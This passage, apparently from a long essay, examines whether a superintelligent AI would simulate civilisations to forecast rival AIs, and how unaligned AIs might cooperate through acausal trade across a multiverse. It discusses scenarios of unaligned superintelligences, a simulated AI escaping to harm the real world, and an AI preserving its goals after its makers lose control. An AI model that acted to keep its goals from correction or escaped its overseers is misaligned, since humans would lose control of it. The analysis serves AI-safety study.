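| Correlation between branches | Independent runs that 9,900 branches are worth | Independent runs per unit of computation |
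|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,900 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 4,975 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 908 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 196 | 1 |
| 1 | 99 | 0.5 |

Running every history from scratch gives one independent run per unit. In this example, the tree is much better if accidents in the last one per cent of history mostly decide which AI a civilisation builds. It saves no computation if half the variation was settled earlier, and wastes some if all of it was. A simulator could measure the correlation with a small trial and then choose how many branches to run. Humans can't estimate the correlation from their own history because it has happened only once.

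### Spending runs where the outcome is uncertain

A reader of *Our Reality* proposed another way to save computation, which he called importance sampling, and illustrated it with a program that plays poker. Testing the program on 100 million random hands would waste most of the effort on hands that it always folds. It is better to deal 100,000 opening hands, play each one out 100 times, pick the 10,000 with the most variable results, and play each of those another 1,000 times. The tester can then repeat the selection at later stages of the game. The two rounds he described take 20 million hands, most of which are informative.

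A simulator could do the same with civilisations. Suppose that nine in ten starting conditions always lead to an aligned AI and the tenth leads to an unaligned AI half the time, so the true share of unaligned AIs is five per cent. A simulator that chose starting conditions at random would need 1,900 runs to estimate this share to within a tenth of its value. If it already knew which starting conditions had uncertain outcomes, it could run only those, 100 times in total, and find that about half led to an unaligned AI. It would then divide by ten, because those conditions are a tenth of the total. Without the division, its estimate would be 50 per cent, because the runs over-represent civilisations whose outcome was uncertain.

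Finding out which starting conditions are open also takes simulation runs, and a few may not be enough. If a condition leads to a dangerous AI in one of every 100 histories, there is an 82 per cent chance that none of 20 trial runs will produce one.

Miller and Turchin use this kind of reasoning when they suggest that a simulator would run fewer simulations of species wise enough to build only aligned AIs, because those AIs vary less. Another commenter suggested concentrating simulations on chance events shortly before the AI arrives, such as whether a president survives an assassination attempt. These would help estimate how often bad luck leads a cautious species to build an unaligned AI, or good luck keeps a careless one from doing so.

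### Whether coarse models would do

A commenter on *Our Reality* pointed out that engineers simulate a car without simulating its molecules, and argued that reproducing the Earth in detail would likewise be wasteful if the aim were only to find out what sort of AI humans would create. The same resources could run a vastly larger number of simplified simulations, which might contain no conscious beings and still predict roughly what AI would result. When Miller replied that our own world might not be simulated at the molecular level either, the commenter suggested that even simulating individual people might be more detail than necessary.

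Others thought that little besides the people needed to be simulated in detail. One reader argued that brains must be simulated well enough to make decisions as evolved organisms would, and guessed that this might take 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second per brain, or a couple of orders of magnitude more. That is 1,000 to 100,000 times less than Bostrom's upper figure. He added that the simulator might reproduce only the key decision-makers in full. Turchin and colleagues likewise describe a simulation that models in full detail only the people who could affect the outcome, and estimate that about 1,000 people work on preventing global catastrophes.

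The rest of the population may not be much easier to simulate. Bostrom calls such partly simulated humans "shadow-people", and is unsure how much computation they would save and whether anything could behave exactly like a person without being conscious. A forecaster can accept a rougher imitation of most people than Bostrom has in mind, as long as their votes, purchases and inventions follow the right patterns. But the key decision-makers have parents, colleagues and rivals, so the number of people who need to be simulated in full detail could grow quickly.

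Engineers trust their simplified models of car crashes because they have checked them against real crashes, but the simulator has only one real civilisation to check against, its own makers. It could instead run a small number of very detailed simulations, adjust a coarse model until it gave the same results, and then run the coarse model millions of times. It would then need far fewer detailed simulations than the sample sizes above suggest.

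How an AI makes the forecast affects whether it simulates any conscious people. The forecast depends on what the simulated people do, not on whether they feel anything. Turchin and colleagues point out that most simulations might lack consciousness if it takes extra computation and does not improve the result, though it may also come automatically with the right kind of computation. A model whose smallest units are companies and governments would contain no people.

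### Whether the AI could do without sampling

Miller and Turchin concede that it might be more efficient to estimate the distribution of AIs directly, without simulations. Tallinn thought this might be impossible. He suggested that if the universe is computable, even a superintelligence might have to run simulations to make predictions. The idea is that some processes have no shortcut, so the only way to learn where they lead is to carry out every step.

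That is a good argument about particular histories, but a weaker one about the share of civilisations that reach a given outcome. If two companies are racing to build an AI and the winner depends on who slept badly before a meeting, no theory will identify the winner. Shares may be easier to predict, just as the temperature and pressure of the air in a room are easy to predict even though nobody can follow every molecule. Tallinn himself noted that the motions of individual atoms mostly cancel out, so astronomers can predict a planet's path without adding them up. It is unknown whether civilisations follow simple statistical laws like these, but a superintelligence would be well placed to find any that exist.

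The AI would also have evidence from sources other than simulations. It could study the records of its makers, and it would presumably have a much better theory of evolution than ours. An expanding AI would hold many planets with simple life and could see how real biospheres differ, although it would get this evidence only after it had begun to expand. To learn how training shapes an AI's goals, it could train many small AIs by different methods, without simulating the civilisations that might use those methods. The AI would then need simulations only for what it could not learn in these ways, such as how often civilisations choose one training method over another.

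A related possibility is that a species' evolved temperament determines what it wants, and therefore which AI it builds. The simulator could then sample species and ignore their histories, and simulating a few families or small groups might be enough. But humans are a single species and have produced societies with very different aims, and which society builds the first superintelligent AI may be an accident. The argument also fails if most AIs are unaligned for technical reasons that have little to do with their makers' temperament. The correlation in the table above is one way to express how much biology matters. If biology determined everything, every branch from a given species would end in the same kind of AI.

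The opposite worry is that neither biology nor history matters, because all superintelligences reach the same conduct by reasoning, whatever their goals. This objection counts against forecasting only if strategic theory can be trusted. A doubtful simulator could check the theory with a fairly small sample. If 300 independent runs all produced AIs that behaved alike, it could be about 95 per cent confident that less than one per cent of runs would produce exceptions. So convergence would greatly reduce the number of runs needed, but the first few hundred would still be useful. The check requires judging how a mature AI would behave, which is hard if the run stops early.

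### What more runs cannot fix

Extra runs reduce sampling error but don't correct mistakes in the starting conditions, so they can make a simulator more confident of a wrong figure. Suppose four per cent of civilisations descended from pack hunters build a certain dangerous kind of AI, and only 0.25 per cent of all others do. If the simulator assumes that the descendants of pack hunters make up 20 per cent of civilisations, its estimate for all civilisations will approach one per cent as it does more runs. If they actually make up 40 per cent, the correct figure is 1.75 per cent.

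The simulator could reduce the problem by starting further back. The distribution of planets follows from physics and astronomy, which a superintelligence could know well, and simulated evolution would then determine how common pack hunters are. Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, mentions that civilisations might run simulations to study the origin of life on various planets. Simulating evolution would take extra computation, which might be a small or an enormous amount. A simulator therefore has to choose between saving computation and starting from conditions it can be confident about.

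Further runs also stop being useful at some point. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs, and an AI may need very little precision to decide. In the earlier example of a defence that used 20 units of resources, the AI had to find out whether 10 per cent or 50 per cent of its possible neighbours were aggressive. If it did twenty accurate, independent runs and built the defence whenever six or more produced an aggressive AI, it would choose correctly about 98 per cent of the time.

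One commenter doubted the forecasting motive for a similar reason. He thought humans were not clever enough to invent an AI that the simulators had not already seen or thought of. That would count against simulating us to discover new kinds of AI, but not against simulating us to measure how common the known kinds are. Miller, who assumes that each run takes very few resources, compared a run to the United States sending a long-range bomber to photograph Japan during the Second World War. If runs are that easy, an AI might do far more than 20 to look for rare but catastrophic rivals. On the assumptions used above, measuring the frequency of a one-in-a-million kind to within a tenth of its value would take about 100 million runs.

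### Where a run would stop

The simulator has two reasons to stop before the simulated AI is complete. The first is that continuing might take too much computation. Bostrom suggests that this might be true of simulating even a single posthuman civilisation, in which case simulators would end a run as its inhabitants approached that stage. Turchin and colleagues add that a new superintelligence would probably start running simulations of its own, and the demand for computation would then rise sharply. The second reason is that continuing might be dangerous. Miller and Turchin argue that a simulated superintelligence might find a way to harm the real world, and that real AIs of the same kind might regard simulating it as a hostile act.

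Stopping early also provides more samples because, as Tomasik observes, the resources for one long simulation are enough to run many short ones. Miller and Turchin think a run might end even before the AI arrives, if the civilisation does something that guarantees a particular type of AI.

But the simulator wants to know about the AI. Turchin and colleagues argue that if a run ends before self-improving AI appears, it misses the most interesting data, and if it ends afterwards, it requires enormous resources. A sceptical reader of *Our Reality* thought this defeated the whole idea. A superintelligence would continue to change long after any feasible run had stopped, so studying its origins would be like studying human psychology by examining the single-celled organisms humans evolved from. He would prefer to build weapons and study advanced game theory.

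The comparison with bacteria seems too pessimistic. Bacteria have no plans for their descendants, but an AI that understands its own goals has a reason to preserve them as it improves, because a successor with different goals would do less to achieve the current ones. If it succeeds, it will meet the simulator with the same goals it had when its makers lost control. The risky period comes before then, when the AI may be able to rewrite itself but not yet without changing its goals. A simulation that stopped when the makers lost control could end during this period.

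The simulator could also examine the unfinished AI without running it. The simulator would have the complete design, every training record and a superintelligence's understanding of how minds work, and it would remember its own development from a similar beginning. No one knows how well it could predict an AI's eventual character from these.

The simulator would not need to classify every AI correctly, as long as it knew how often it was wrong. Suppose it misjudges one in five aggressive AIs as peaceful, and one in five peaceful AIs as aggressive. If 10 per cent were really aggressive, 26 per cent would appear to be; if 50 per cent were, 50 per cent would appear to be. About 60 runs would distinguish these two cases as reliably as 20 runs without errors. But if the simulator did not know its error rate, it could not tell whether an apparent share of 26 per cent meant that many aggressive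 AIs or far fewer, and more runs would not help. To measure the error rate, it would have to let some simulated AIs develop fully and compare them with its predictions. A few dozen full runs might be enough to correct the results of thousands of short ones, but they would need more computation and be more dangerous.

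## Acausal trade: how agents without contact could cooperate

An AI that expected never to meet another superintelligence could still gain from acausal trade. In such a trade, each party does something the other wants, based on what it infers about the other's choice, and both end up better off by their own standards.

LessWrong's *Acausal trade* illustrates the gains with two agents, one whose goal mainly requires time and one whose goal mainly requires space. Either might be in a universe that suits the other's goal better. Suppose both are, and each can produce either one unit of what it wants or ten of what the other wants. If they work for each other, each goal advances by ten units instead of one, even though nothing passes between the universes.

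An agent can gain from acausal trade only if it cares about what happens in places it will never see. People often do, since they care about strangers in distant countries and about suffering that ended centuries ago. A paperclip maximiser could gain if it wants as many paperclips as possible in the whole of reality, but not if it only wants them within its own reach.

Ordinary traders rely on contracts, reputation and the prospect of retaliation. Acausal traders have none of these, because neither can punish the other for failing to deliver. Unlike altruists, they help strangers as a means to their own goals, which limits whom they help. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, points out that an acausal trader has no such reason to help young children or animals, since they do not reason about choices of this kind.

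Unlike a trade, which leaves both parties better off than if they had ignored each other, a threat makes the victim choose between complying and something worse than being left alone. An agent could in principle threaten another it cannot contact, by being disposed to do something the victim hates unless it predicts that the victim will comply. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, sees no explicit threats in evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), but thinks threats might still influence which compromise the parties settle on.

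### Two copies of one program

Suppose someone runs the same program in two separate rooms. Each copy can cooperate, giving up one unit so that the other copy gets three, or defect, giving up nothing. Each is programmed to get as many units as possible for itself. The table shows what one copy gains.

| | The other copy cooperates | The other copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| This copy cooperates | 2 | −1 |
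| This copy defects | 3 | 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best effects. Its choice can't affect what the copy in the other room does. Defecting gains the agent three units instead of two if the copy cooperates, and avoids a loss of one if the copy defects. So an agent following CDT defects. Its copy reasons the same way, and both end up with nothing.

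An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would lead it to expect the best outcome if it learned that it had chosen that act. Each copy's choice is nearly conclusive evidence of the other's, because both run the same program on the same problem. A copy should therefore expect two units if it cooperates and none if it defects, so a copy following EDT cooperates.

Functional decision theory (FDT) gives the same answer for a different reason. An agent following FDT treats its choice as the output of a procedure and picks the output that would have the best results everywhere the procedure runs. The procedure runs in both rooms, so either both copies cooperate or both defect. An agent following updateless decision theory (UDT) acts on the policy it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything about its situation. A program that did not yet know which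 room it would be in would want both copies to cooperate.

EDT and FDT can disagree when a correlation comes from something other than shared reasoning. Oesterheld discusses a standard example, in which a gene makes people fond of chewing gum and also prone to fatal throat abscesses. Chewing gum protects against the abscesses. Among carriers of the gene, 89 per cent of chewers die of abscesses, compared with 99 per cent of non-chewers; among everyone else, the figures are 8 and 11 per cent. A person who treated every correlation as a reason would give up gum, because chewing it is evidence of having the gene. FDT recommends chewing, because the gene does not run anyone's decision procedure.

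Critics of EDT use such cases to argue that it recommends actions that would be good news instead of actions that improve the outcome. Oesterheld replies that even EDT may recommend chewing. If the gene works by making people crave gum, someone who decides by thinking about the study learns little about their genes from the decision. In any case, the objection does not affect the two copies, whose choices agree because they reason in the same way.

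### How strong the correlation must be

Few agents are exact copies, so an evidential reasoner has to ask how much its own cooperation raises the probability that the other cooperates. Let $p_C$ be the probability that the other cooperates if I do, and $p_D$ the probability that it cooperates if I do not. Cooperating costs me $c$, and I gain $b$ if the other cooperates. My expected gain is $p_C b - c$ if I cooperate and $p_D b$ if I defect, so I should cooperate when

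$$(p_C - p_D)\,b > c$$

With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, the rise in probability must exceed one third.

| Chance that the other cooperates if I do | Chance if I do not | Rise | Expected gain from cooperating | Expected gain from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100 points | 2 | 0 |
| 80% | 20% | 60 points | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 40% | 20 points | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 95% | 95% | 0 points | 1.85 | 2.85 |

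In the last row, the partner is almost sure to cooperate whatever I do. I have no evidential reason to cooperate with it, because my choice is no evidence of what it will choose.

A larger benefit reduces the correlation needed. If I could give up one unit for a chance to gain 100, it would be enough for the other agent to be just over one percentage point more likely to cooperate when I do. But nobody has a general method for calculating this difference. Oesterheld thinks such a method would have to come from a full theory of how agents should reason about a world that contains them. For now, people rely on intuitions about which decisions resemble each other.

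### Cooperation between similar reasoners

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called cooperation based on similar reasoning "superrationality". In Oesterheld's version of Hofstadter's game, 20 people receive the same letter and may not confer. Each can cooperate, which gives every other player $2, or defect, which gives the defector $5. Everyone gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect. Cooperating earns a player more if it raises the chance that each of the other 19 players cooperates by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points.

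Hofstadter compared the players to schoolchildren dividing 507 by 13, who all get 39 though none of them affects another's answer. But when he tried a game of this kind on friends and colleagues, 14 defected and only six cooperated, one of them after tossing a coin. An argument that seems inevitable to one clever person may not occur to another, or may not convince them.

Oesterheld applied superrationality to a multiverse, meaning any reality large enough to hold a great many agents, most of whom can never interact with us. Some of them presumably think about such choices much as we do but have different goals. Suppose one agent cares only about reducing suffering but lives where little remains. It can add one unit to its own cause or 100 units to the goals of others. Elsewhere, an agent that cares about art has almost run out of ways to make its world more interesting but could easily relieve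 a lot of suffering. If the two think alike, the first agent's decision to help with other goals is evidence that the second helps too, in which case both causes gain.

Oesterheld called this multiverse-wide superrationality, now usually known as evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). The correlation with any one partner may be very weak. But if an agent's choice to cooperate is evidence that each of a billion others is one percentage point more likely to cooperate, the agent can expect ten million more of them to do so.

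An agent may help others that can do nothing for it in return, because its choice to help is evidence that agents able to help it will do so. Oesterheld explains in a forum post, *Invitation to comment on a draft*, that agents don't have to check who kept their side of the bargain. They only need to know, before choosing, that the others reason in a similar way.

An agent cannot avoid the burden of cooperating by making an exception of itself. If a paperclip maximiser settles on the policy "everyone should cooperate except paperclip maximisers", it should expect a staple maximiser to exempt staple maximisers in the same way.

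Evidential cooperation depends on agents not knowing too much about what the others will choose. Oesterheld imagines a player in Hofstadter's game who is about to post a card marked "cooperate". A postal worker who predicts players almost perfectly tells her that 18 of the other 19 will defect. Her choice is no longer useful evidence about theirs, so EDT recommends defecting. It would recommend the same if she learned that all 19 would cooperate. If the postal worker told every player what the others would do, evidential reasoners would all defect and be worse off than if they hadn't been told.

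An updateless agent would still cooperate, because before hearing the prediction it would have wanted every player like itself to commit to cooperating whatever the prediction was. By contrast, an AI that follows EDT may lose its reason to cooperate if it simulates a possible partner and watches the partner decide.

### Cooperation through mutual prediction

Agents that reason quite differently could still trade if each could predict the other. Each would follow a rule such as "cooperate if the other agent will cooperate, and otherwise defect". Neither agent's choice would causally affect the other agent, but each would choose based on a prediction of what the other will do.

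If two programs try to predict each other by running each other, the first must simulate the second simulating the first, and so on without end. Oesterheld cites 2014 work by Barasz and colleagues that avoids this by using proofs. Each program has the other's code and cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate.

The two programs cooperate because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. The theorem applies when a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof. The system can then prove the statement itself. Let the statement be "both programs cooperate". If it had a proof, each program would find the proof and cooperate, as its rule requires, which would make the statement true. The programs can prove this from each other's code, so the theorem guarantees that the statement itself has a proof. Both programs find that proof and cooperate. A program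 that always defects cannot exploit them, because there is no proof that it cooperates.

These proofs concern short programs with published code, which are much easier to predict than a superintelligence in another universe. They still show that agents can cooperate even though each one's choice depends on predicting the other's, and that the agents need not resemble each other or share any goals.

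An agent might plan to back out at the last moment, after its partner has committed itself. According to LessWrong's entry on acausal trade, a sufficiently good predictor would foresee this and would already have defected. But if the partner would often fail to spot a cheat, the agent might gain by cheating.

ECL therefore works between agents that reason similarly, even if they know little about any particular partner. Trade through mutual prediction doesn't require similar reasoning, but the agents must know a lot about each other. Oesterheld treats superrationality as a special case of acausal trade in which what the agents already know implies that their decisions are correlated, so neither has to model the other. This is why he recommends it to humans, whereas writers on mutual prediction usually have superintelligent AIs in mind.

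### Whether an unaligned AI would refuse

Being unaligned would not in itself stop an AI from trading, because decision theories apply whatever an agent's goals are. In Oesterheld's example, 20 sadists play Hofstadter's game for hours of torture instead of money, and they have as much reason to cooperate as people playing for money. An unaligned AI might lack a reason to trade if its only goal were purely local, such as keeping its own reward signal high, because no distant partner could help it achieve that.

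An AI that followed CDT would refuse to trade acausally even if its goal covered the whole multiverse, because its choice has no effect on what unreachable agents do. CDT is a respectable position among people who have studied the question. Decision theories are usually tested on Newcomb's problem, in which a nearly perfect predictor offers you a transparent box containing $1,000 and a closed box containing $1 million if the predictor foresaw that you would take only the closed box, and nothing if it foresaw that you would take both. Under CDT, you should take both, because the money is already in place. In a survey of professional philosophers that Oesterheld cites, about 30 per cent favoured taking both boxes and about 20 per cent favoured taking one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour taking both.

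However, a CDT agent has a reason to change how it makes decisions. Suppose it learns that someone will copy it tonight and make the copies play Hofstadter's game tomorrow. It won't be able to influence the copies once they exist, but it can turn itself into a cooperator today, and the copies will inherit the change. It has the same reason to change if someone will later examine it to predict what it will do. It could prepare for all such cases at once by adopting a general rule to do whatever it would have committed itself to do when it adopted the rule.

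This would make it a better partner for neighbours that may one day inspect its code, but it would not lead to trade with agents it can never affect. The rewrite cannot affect those agents' predictions, so CDT gives the AI no reason to take them into account. The same applies if a distant AI predicts the first AI by simulating the civilisation that built it, because the first AI cannot affect that simulation by changing itself.

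Oesterheld finds a partial exception under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe constantly splits into branches. Branches that split off after the rewrite contain descendants of the rewritten agent, and these descendants would cooperate with one another. But they would mostly share the agent's goals, so they would have less to trade.

Uncertainty about decision theory might also make an AI more willing to cooperate. An AI that thought CDT was probably correct, but gave some credence to EDT, might decide that the possible gains from cooperating with a vast number of agents outweighed the little it would give up. To decide this, it would have to compare the stakes under the two theories, which an AI firmly convinced of CDT would not do.

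### What training might produce

An AI's decision theory may depend on how its makers trained it. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* (2026) describes an experiment that trained Kimi K2.6, a Chinese language model, on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each attempt's score was its average payoff against the other attempts in its group, and training reinforced attempts that scored above the group's average. A group of cooperators earns more than a group of defectors, but defectors always outscore cooperators within a mixed group, so the training favoured defection.

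Afterwards, when asked an open question about which decision theory is correct, Kimi named CDT 3.4 times as often as before. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two American models used for comparison, each chose FDT in all 100 answers. The experimenters stress that their setting was very simplified and that they showed only that the effect is possible. What a language model writes about decision theory is also weak evidence about how a superintelligence would act.

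Selection can also favour agents that cooperate with their copies. Oesterheld describes a planet where near-copies regularly play such games and reproduce in proportion to their winnings. Agents that cooperate with close copies and defect against everyone else will leave more descendants there than agents that always defect. Whether an AI learns to cooperate with its copies therefore depends partly on whether training rewards it for their combined winnings or for doing better than they do.

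### Whether very different minds are correlated

Even if two AIs both accept EDT, one AI's decision might be poor evidence about the other's. Oesterheld cautions that if an agent acts only for a certain reason, its act is no evidence about what agents who do not care about that reason will do. But he thinks the decision to cooperate usually rests on reasons that do not depend on any particular goal. An AI might reason that it should help others whenever they would gain much more than it would lose, which makes as much sense for an AI that wants to make staples as for one that wants to make paperclips.

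DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who do not. He thinks this is a problem for humans and early AIs, and probably for advanced superintelligences too.

For example, suppose a multiverse contains equal and very large numbers of paperclip maximisers and staple maximisers, and each can give up one unit of its own product to make three of the other's. If one paperclip maximiser cooperates, that is evidence that staple maximisers will too, and each that does adds three units of paperclips. But it is also evidence that other paperclip maximisers will cooperate, and each that does makes one unit fewer. With so many agents, the first maximiser's own unit is negligible. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile for it only if three times the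 expected increase in cooperating staple maximisers exceeds the expected increase in cooperating paperclip maximisers.

So if its decision makes each fellow paperclip maximiser 90 percentage points more likely to cooperate, it must make each staple maximiser more than 30 percentage points more likely to do so. Having more agents does not help, because it multiplies the losses as well as the gains. In Treutlein's model, too, when there are many agents, the gains from other kinds of agent must outweigh the losses from one's own kind.

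Defenders of ECL can reply that superintelligent AIs may come to reason alike. Evolution and training give minds many quirks at first, but a superintelligence could find and remove those that interfered with its goals. If there is one best way to make such decisions, different AIs might all find it, just as Hofstadter's schoolchildren all get 39. Oesterheld expects two AIs that explicitly use the same decision theory to be more strongly correlated than two humans who are not copies of each other.

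It is less clear that AIs with different decision theories would come to agree. Oesterheld, drawing on the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, explains that experience cannot settle the dispute. If an agent cooperates with its copy and wins, a believer in CDT will say that the copy would have cooperated anyway, and that defecting would have won more. The two sides disagree about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, which nobody observes. A CDT agent that improved itself would adopt the limited rewrite described above and, by its own standards, have no reason to go further.

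Convergence might also undermine cooperation, because a superintelligence that understood perfectly how its counterparts reason might already know what they would choose, and EDT would then give it no reason to cooperate. ECL between superintelligences therefore seems most secure if they are both similar and updateless.

DiGiovanni's doubt applies less to trade through mutual prediction, because an agent trading this way makes its cooperation depend on its partner's cooperation and does not rely on the two being alike. Neither form of trade requires every AI to take part. If nine in ten superintelligences followed CDT and refused, the rest could still trade with one another. They would have fewer partners and would want to direct their help towards goals that other traders hold.

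## How a multiverse changes both motives

A multiverse could contain a great many partners for acausal trade, but it doesn't add any rivals that an AI could meet. The number and kinds of partners depend on which sort of large world exists.

### Four kinds of large world

Tegmark (2007), in *The Multiverse Hierarchy*, sorts the large worlds that physicists have proposed into four levels.

| Kind of large world | What varies within it | What must be true | Support |
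|---|---|---|---|
| Endless space (Level I) | How matter was arranged at the start | Space is infinite, with matter spread evenly through it | Fits observations, though a finite and very large space would too |
| Inflationary regions (Level II) | Also the apparent laws of physics, such as the masses of particles | Early rapid expansion, called inflation, ended in some places and continues in others | Indirect, from the successes of inflation |
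| Quantum branches (Level III) | The outcomes of quantum events | Every possible outcome happens in some branch | A minority view among physicists |
| Mathematical universes (Level IV) | The fundamental equations | Every mathematical structure exists physically | Philosophical argument |

Tegmark calls the first level uncontroversial. Measurements of the radiation left over from the early universe suggest that space is flat, and flat space goes on forever unless it joins up with itself like the surface of a doughnut. Observations have put strong limits on such shapes. In endless space with randomly arranged matter, anything that can happen in a region happens somewhere. Tegmark estimates that the nearest exact copy of our whole observable universe is about $10^{10^{115}}$ metres away. His estimate assumes that such a region has room for $10^{115}$ protons and that each place is either full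 or empty, which allows $2^{10^{115}}$ arrangements.

The regions at the second level are like bubbles in rising dough. The space between them stretches so quickly that someone travelling at the speed of light would never reach another bubble. String theory, a candidate for a theory of all the forces, may allow about $10^{500}$ different sets of apparent laws. Inflation correctly predicted that space is nearly flat and how matter clumps, but nobody has observed another bubble.

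Physicists disagree about the third level. Gibney (2025), in *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?*, reported a survey by the journal *Nature*. According to Gizmodo's *After 100 Years of Quantum Mechanics, Physicists Still Can't Agree on Anything*, 15 per cent chose many-worlds, and the older Copenhagen interpretation was the most popular.

The fourth level is the most speculative. Tegmark argues that it would explain why mathematics describes nature so well. He argues that it would also explain why our universe follows its particular equations, because every other set of equations would describe a universe too.

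A finite space much larger than the part we can see could hold a vast number of partners for acausal trade, so such trade does not require the more exotic levels of multiverse.

### Forecasting needs only the reachable part

AIs in other bubble universes or quantum branches could never attack the simulator, so they don't affect how much of its resources it should devote to defence. Infinite space adds no neighbours either if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, because the AI could then reach only a finite region.

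Including distant universes in the sample could make a simulator's forecast less accurate. Suppose 30 per cent of civilisations under our laws of physics build aggressive AIs, but only 10 per cent do under some other set of laws. A simulator that sampled both equally would estimate 20 per cent and might build too little defence. For an accurate forecast, it should simulate only civilisations that could arise under local physics and use what it knows about nearby stars and planets.

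The simulator can start running simulations without knowing whether space is infinite. Tegmark explains that if the initial conditions were random in the way that inflation predicts, the probability of an outcome in one region equals the share of all regions where it happens. The simulator can therefore use the same simulations to estimate both the chance that it has an aggressive neighbour and the share of similar regions that contain one.

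Endless space limits what any forecast could achieve, because it would contain other copies of the simulator with the same memories and telescope images but different neighbours further out. Tegmark points out that even complete knowledge of the cosmos would not let you compute your own future, because you couldn't tell which copy was you. A superintelligence with that knowledge could still only assign probabilities to what its own neighbours are like.

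### Goals that extend beyond the AI's reach

Unlike forecasting, acausal trade is worthwhile only for an AI that cares about places it cannot affect. Suppose an AI could give up the steel for one paperclip to help a partner in another bubble, and the partner would make ten paperclips there in return. An AI that wants paperclips anywhere would gain nine, but one that wants them only within its own reach would lose one, however reliable its partner is.

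Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, describes an even narrower goal, that of a paperclip maximiser that values only the paperclips it has itself caused to exist. He thinks such an AI might have nothing to gain from acausal trade. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, gives the example of AIs that each want "high reward". Each wants the reward for itself, so one AI's success does nothing for the others, even though their goals sound the same.

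Oesterheld imagines a species, the Namuhs, that understands acausal cooperation but cares only about Namuhs. Their bodies cannot exist under our physics and they do not value simulated Namuhs, so nothing we could do would help them. He also infers from how people give to charity that most humans care more about what happens nearby.

It is hard to say whether an unaligned AI would care only about its own surroundings or about what happens everywhere. Its makers would train it on results they could observe, which might give it goals about its own surroundings. But a goal such as "more paperclips" isn't tied to a location, and the AI might come to apply it everywhere.

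Even AIs with goals that cover all of reality may have nothing to trade, because a trade requires some difference in what they are well placed to do. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a queen wants paperclips, a king in another universe wants staples, and each has 100 tons of steel. If both can make either product equally well, neither gains from a swap, because any steel they spend on the other's goal is unavailable for their own. They would have even more reason to keep to their own products if each became more efficient as they made more of one product.

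Bostrom's 2014 proposal was to build an AI that others could easily pay. Its makers would add to its main goal a wish for a "cookie", such as a particular one-megabyte file, in every region the size of our observable universe. The AI could not make the distant cookies, but other superintelligences could make them almost for free and would gain some influence over it in return. Bostrom hoped that some of those AIs would have values friendly to humans, and so would use their influence on our behalf if our own AI turned out badly. Leaving out a negligible term, the AI would maximise

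$$U = U_1(1 + \gamma U_2)$$

where $U_1$ is how well it does at its main goal, $U_2$ is a measure of success with cookies that runs from 0 to 1, and $\gamma$ sets how much the cookies matter.

Suppose that $\gamma$ is 0.1 and that $U_2$ is the share of independently created AIs that have made a cookie. Raising that share from zero to one per cent raises $U$ by 0.1 per cent. A paperclip maximiser with 100 billion galaxies would give up as many as 100 million of them for that increase. (Bostrom writes a billion, which is ten times what his formula gives.) But if $U_2$ were the share of all regions with a cookie, and only one region in $10^{200}$ had a superintelligence to make one, no trade could raise $U_2$ above $10^{-200}$. The AI would then ignore the cookies. So an AI whose goal covers all of reality can still have almost no reason to trade, depending on how it averages over the regions.

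### What a simulation could find out about partners

In endless space, every kind of civilisation possible under our physics exists somewhere, so a simulator can't learn from simulations whether a partner exists. If a simulation ends with a staple maximiser, the simulator learns that staple maximisers are possible, which it probably knew already. It can still learn how common they are. Suppose one civilisation in 100 produces a staple maximiser and one in a trillion produces an AI that wants silence. Both kinds exist in infinite numbers, but an AI looking for trade should give far more weight to staples than to silence.

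Many-worlds quantum mechanics likewise replaces the question of whether a civilisation exists with the question of how much weight it has. Suppose a quantum event, such as a mutation caused by radiation, gave a civilisation an even chance of evolving. If there is only one branch, the civilisation might not exist. Under many-worlds it certainly exists, in branches that hold half of the total weight. Bostrom notes that many-worlds may therefore leave the expected amount of advanced civilisation unchanged.

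Measure is the name for weight of this kind, which replaces counting when there are too many regions or observers to count. Let $\mu_j$ be the share of the total measure that belongs to civilisations under physical laws of type $j$, and let $p_{jk}$ be the share of those civilisations that build an AI of kind $k$. The weight of that kind of AI across the multiverse is

$$W_k = \sum_j \mu_j \, p_{jk}$$

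A simulator can estimate $p_{jk}$ by running civilisations under each set of laws and recording what they build, but no number of runs would let it estimate $\mu_j$, because it chooses how many runs to give each set. Suppose staple maximisers make up 30 per cent of AIs under one set of laws and two per cent under another. If the two sets have equal measure, the overall figure is 16 per cent. If the first has only one per cent of the measure, it is about 2.3 per cent. The simulator would need a theory of physics to choose between these answers.

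The AI would have to estimate the weight of its own kind in the same way. Oesterheld argues that uncertainty about how common another value system is gives us no special reason to spend resources on our own instead, because we don't know how common ours is either.

### Comparing infinities

Measure is a problem because there is no single correct way to say what proportion of an infinite collection is of a given kind. The answer depends on the order of counting. In the usual order, half of the whole numbers are even. If you list them instead as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one, every number still appears exactly once, but only a third of those you count are even.

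*Life at the Interface of Particle Physics and String Theory* (2013) describes the same problem in inflationary cosmology. If two events each happen infinitely often, dividing one count by the other does not give a probability. Physicists can cut the counts off at some point and take the ratio, but many ways of doing so lead to absurd results. Some imply that universes one second younger than ours are vastly more common. Others imply that most observers are "Boltzmann brains", which form from random fluctuations and have no evolutionary history.

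*Is there any coherent measure for eternal inflation?* (2012) proposes two minimal rules for any reasonable measure, then describes a simple model universe in which no measure can satisfy both. Physicists still suggest solutions, including one in *Bayesian Reasoning in Eternal Inflation* (2022).

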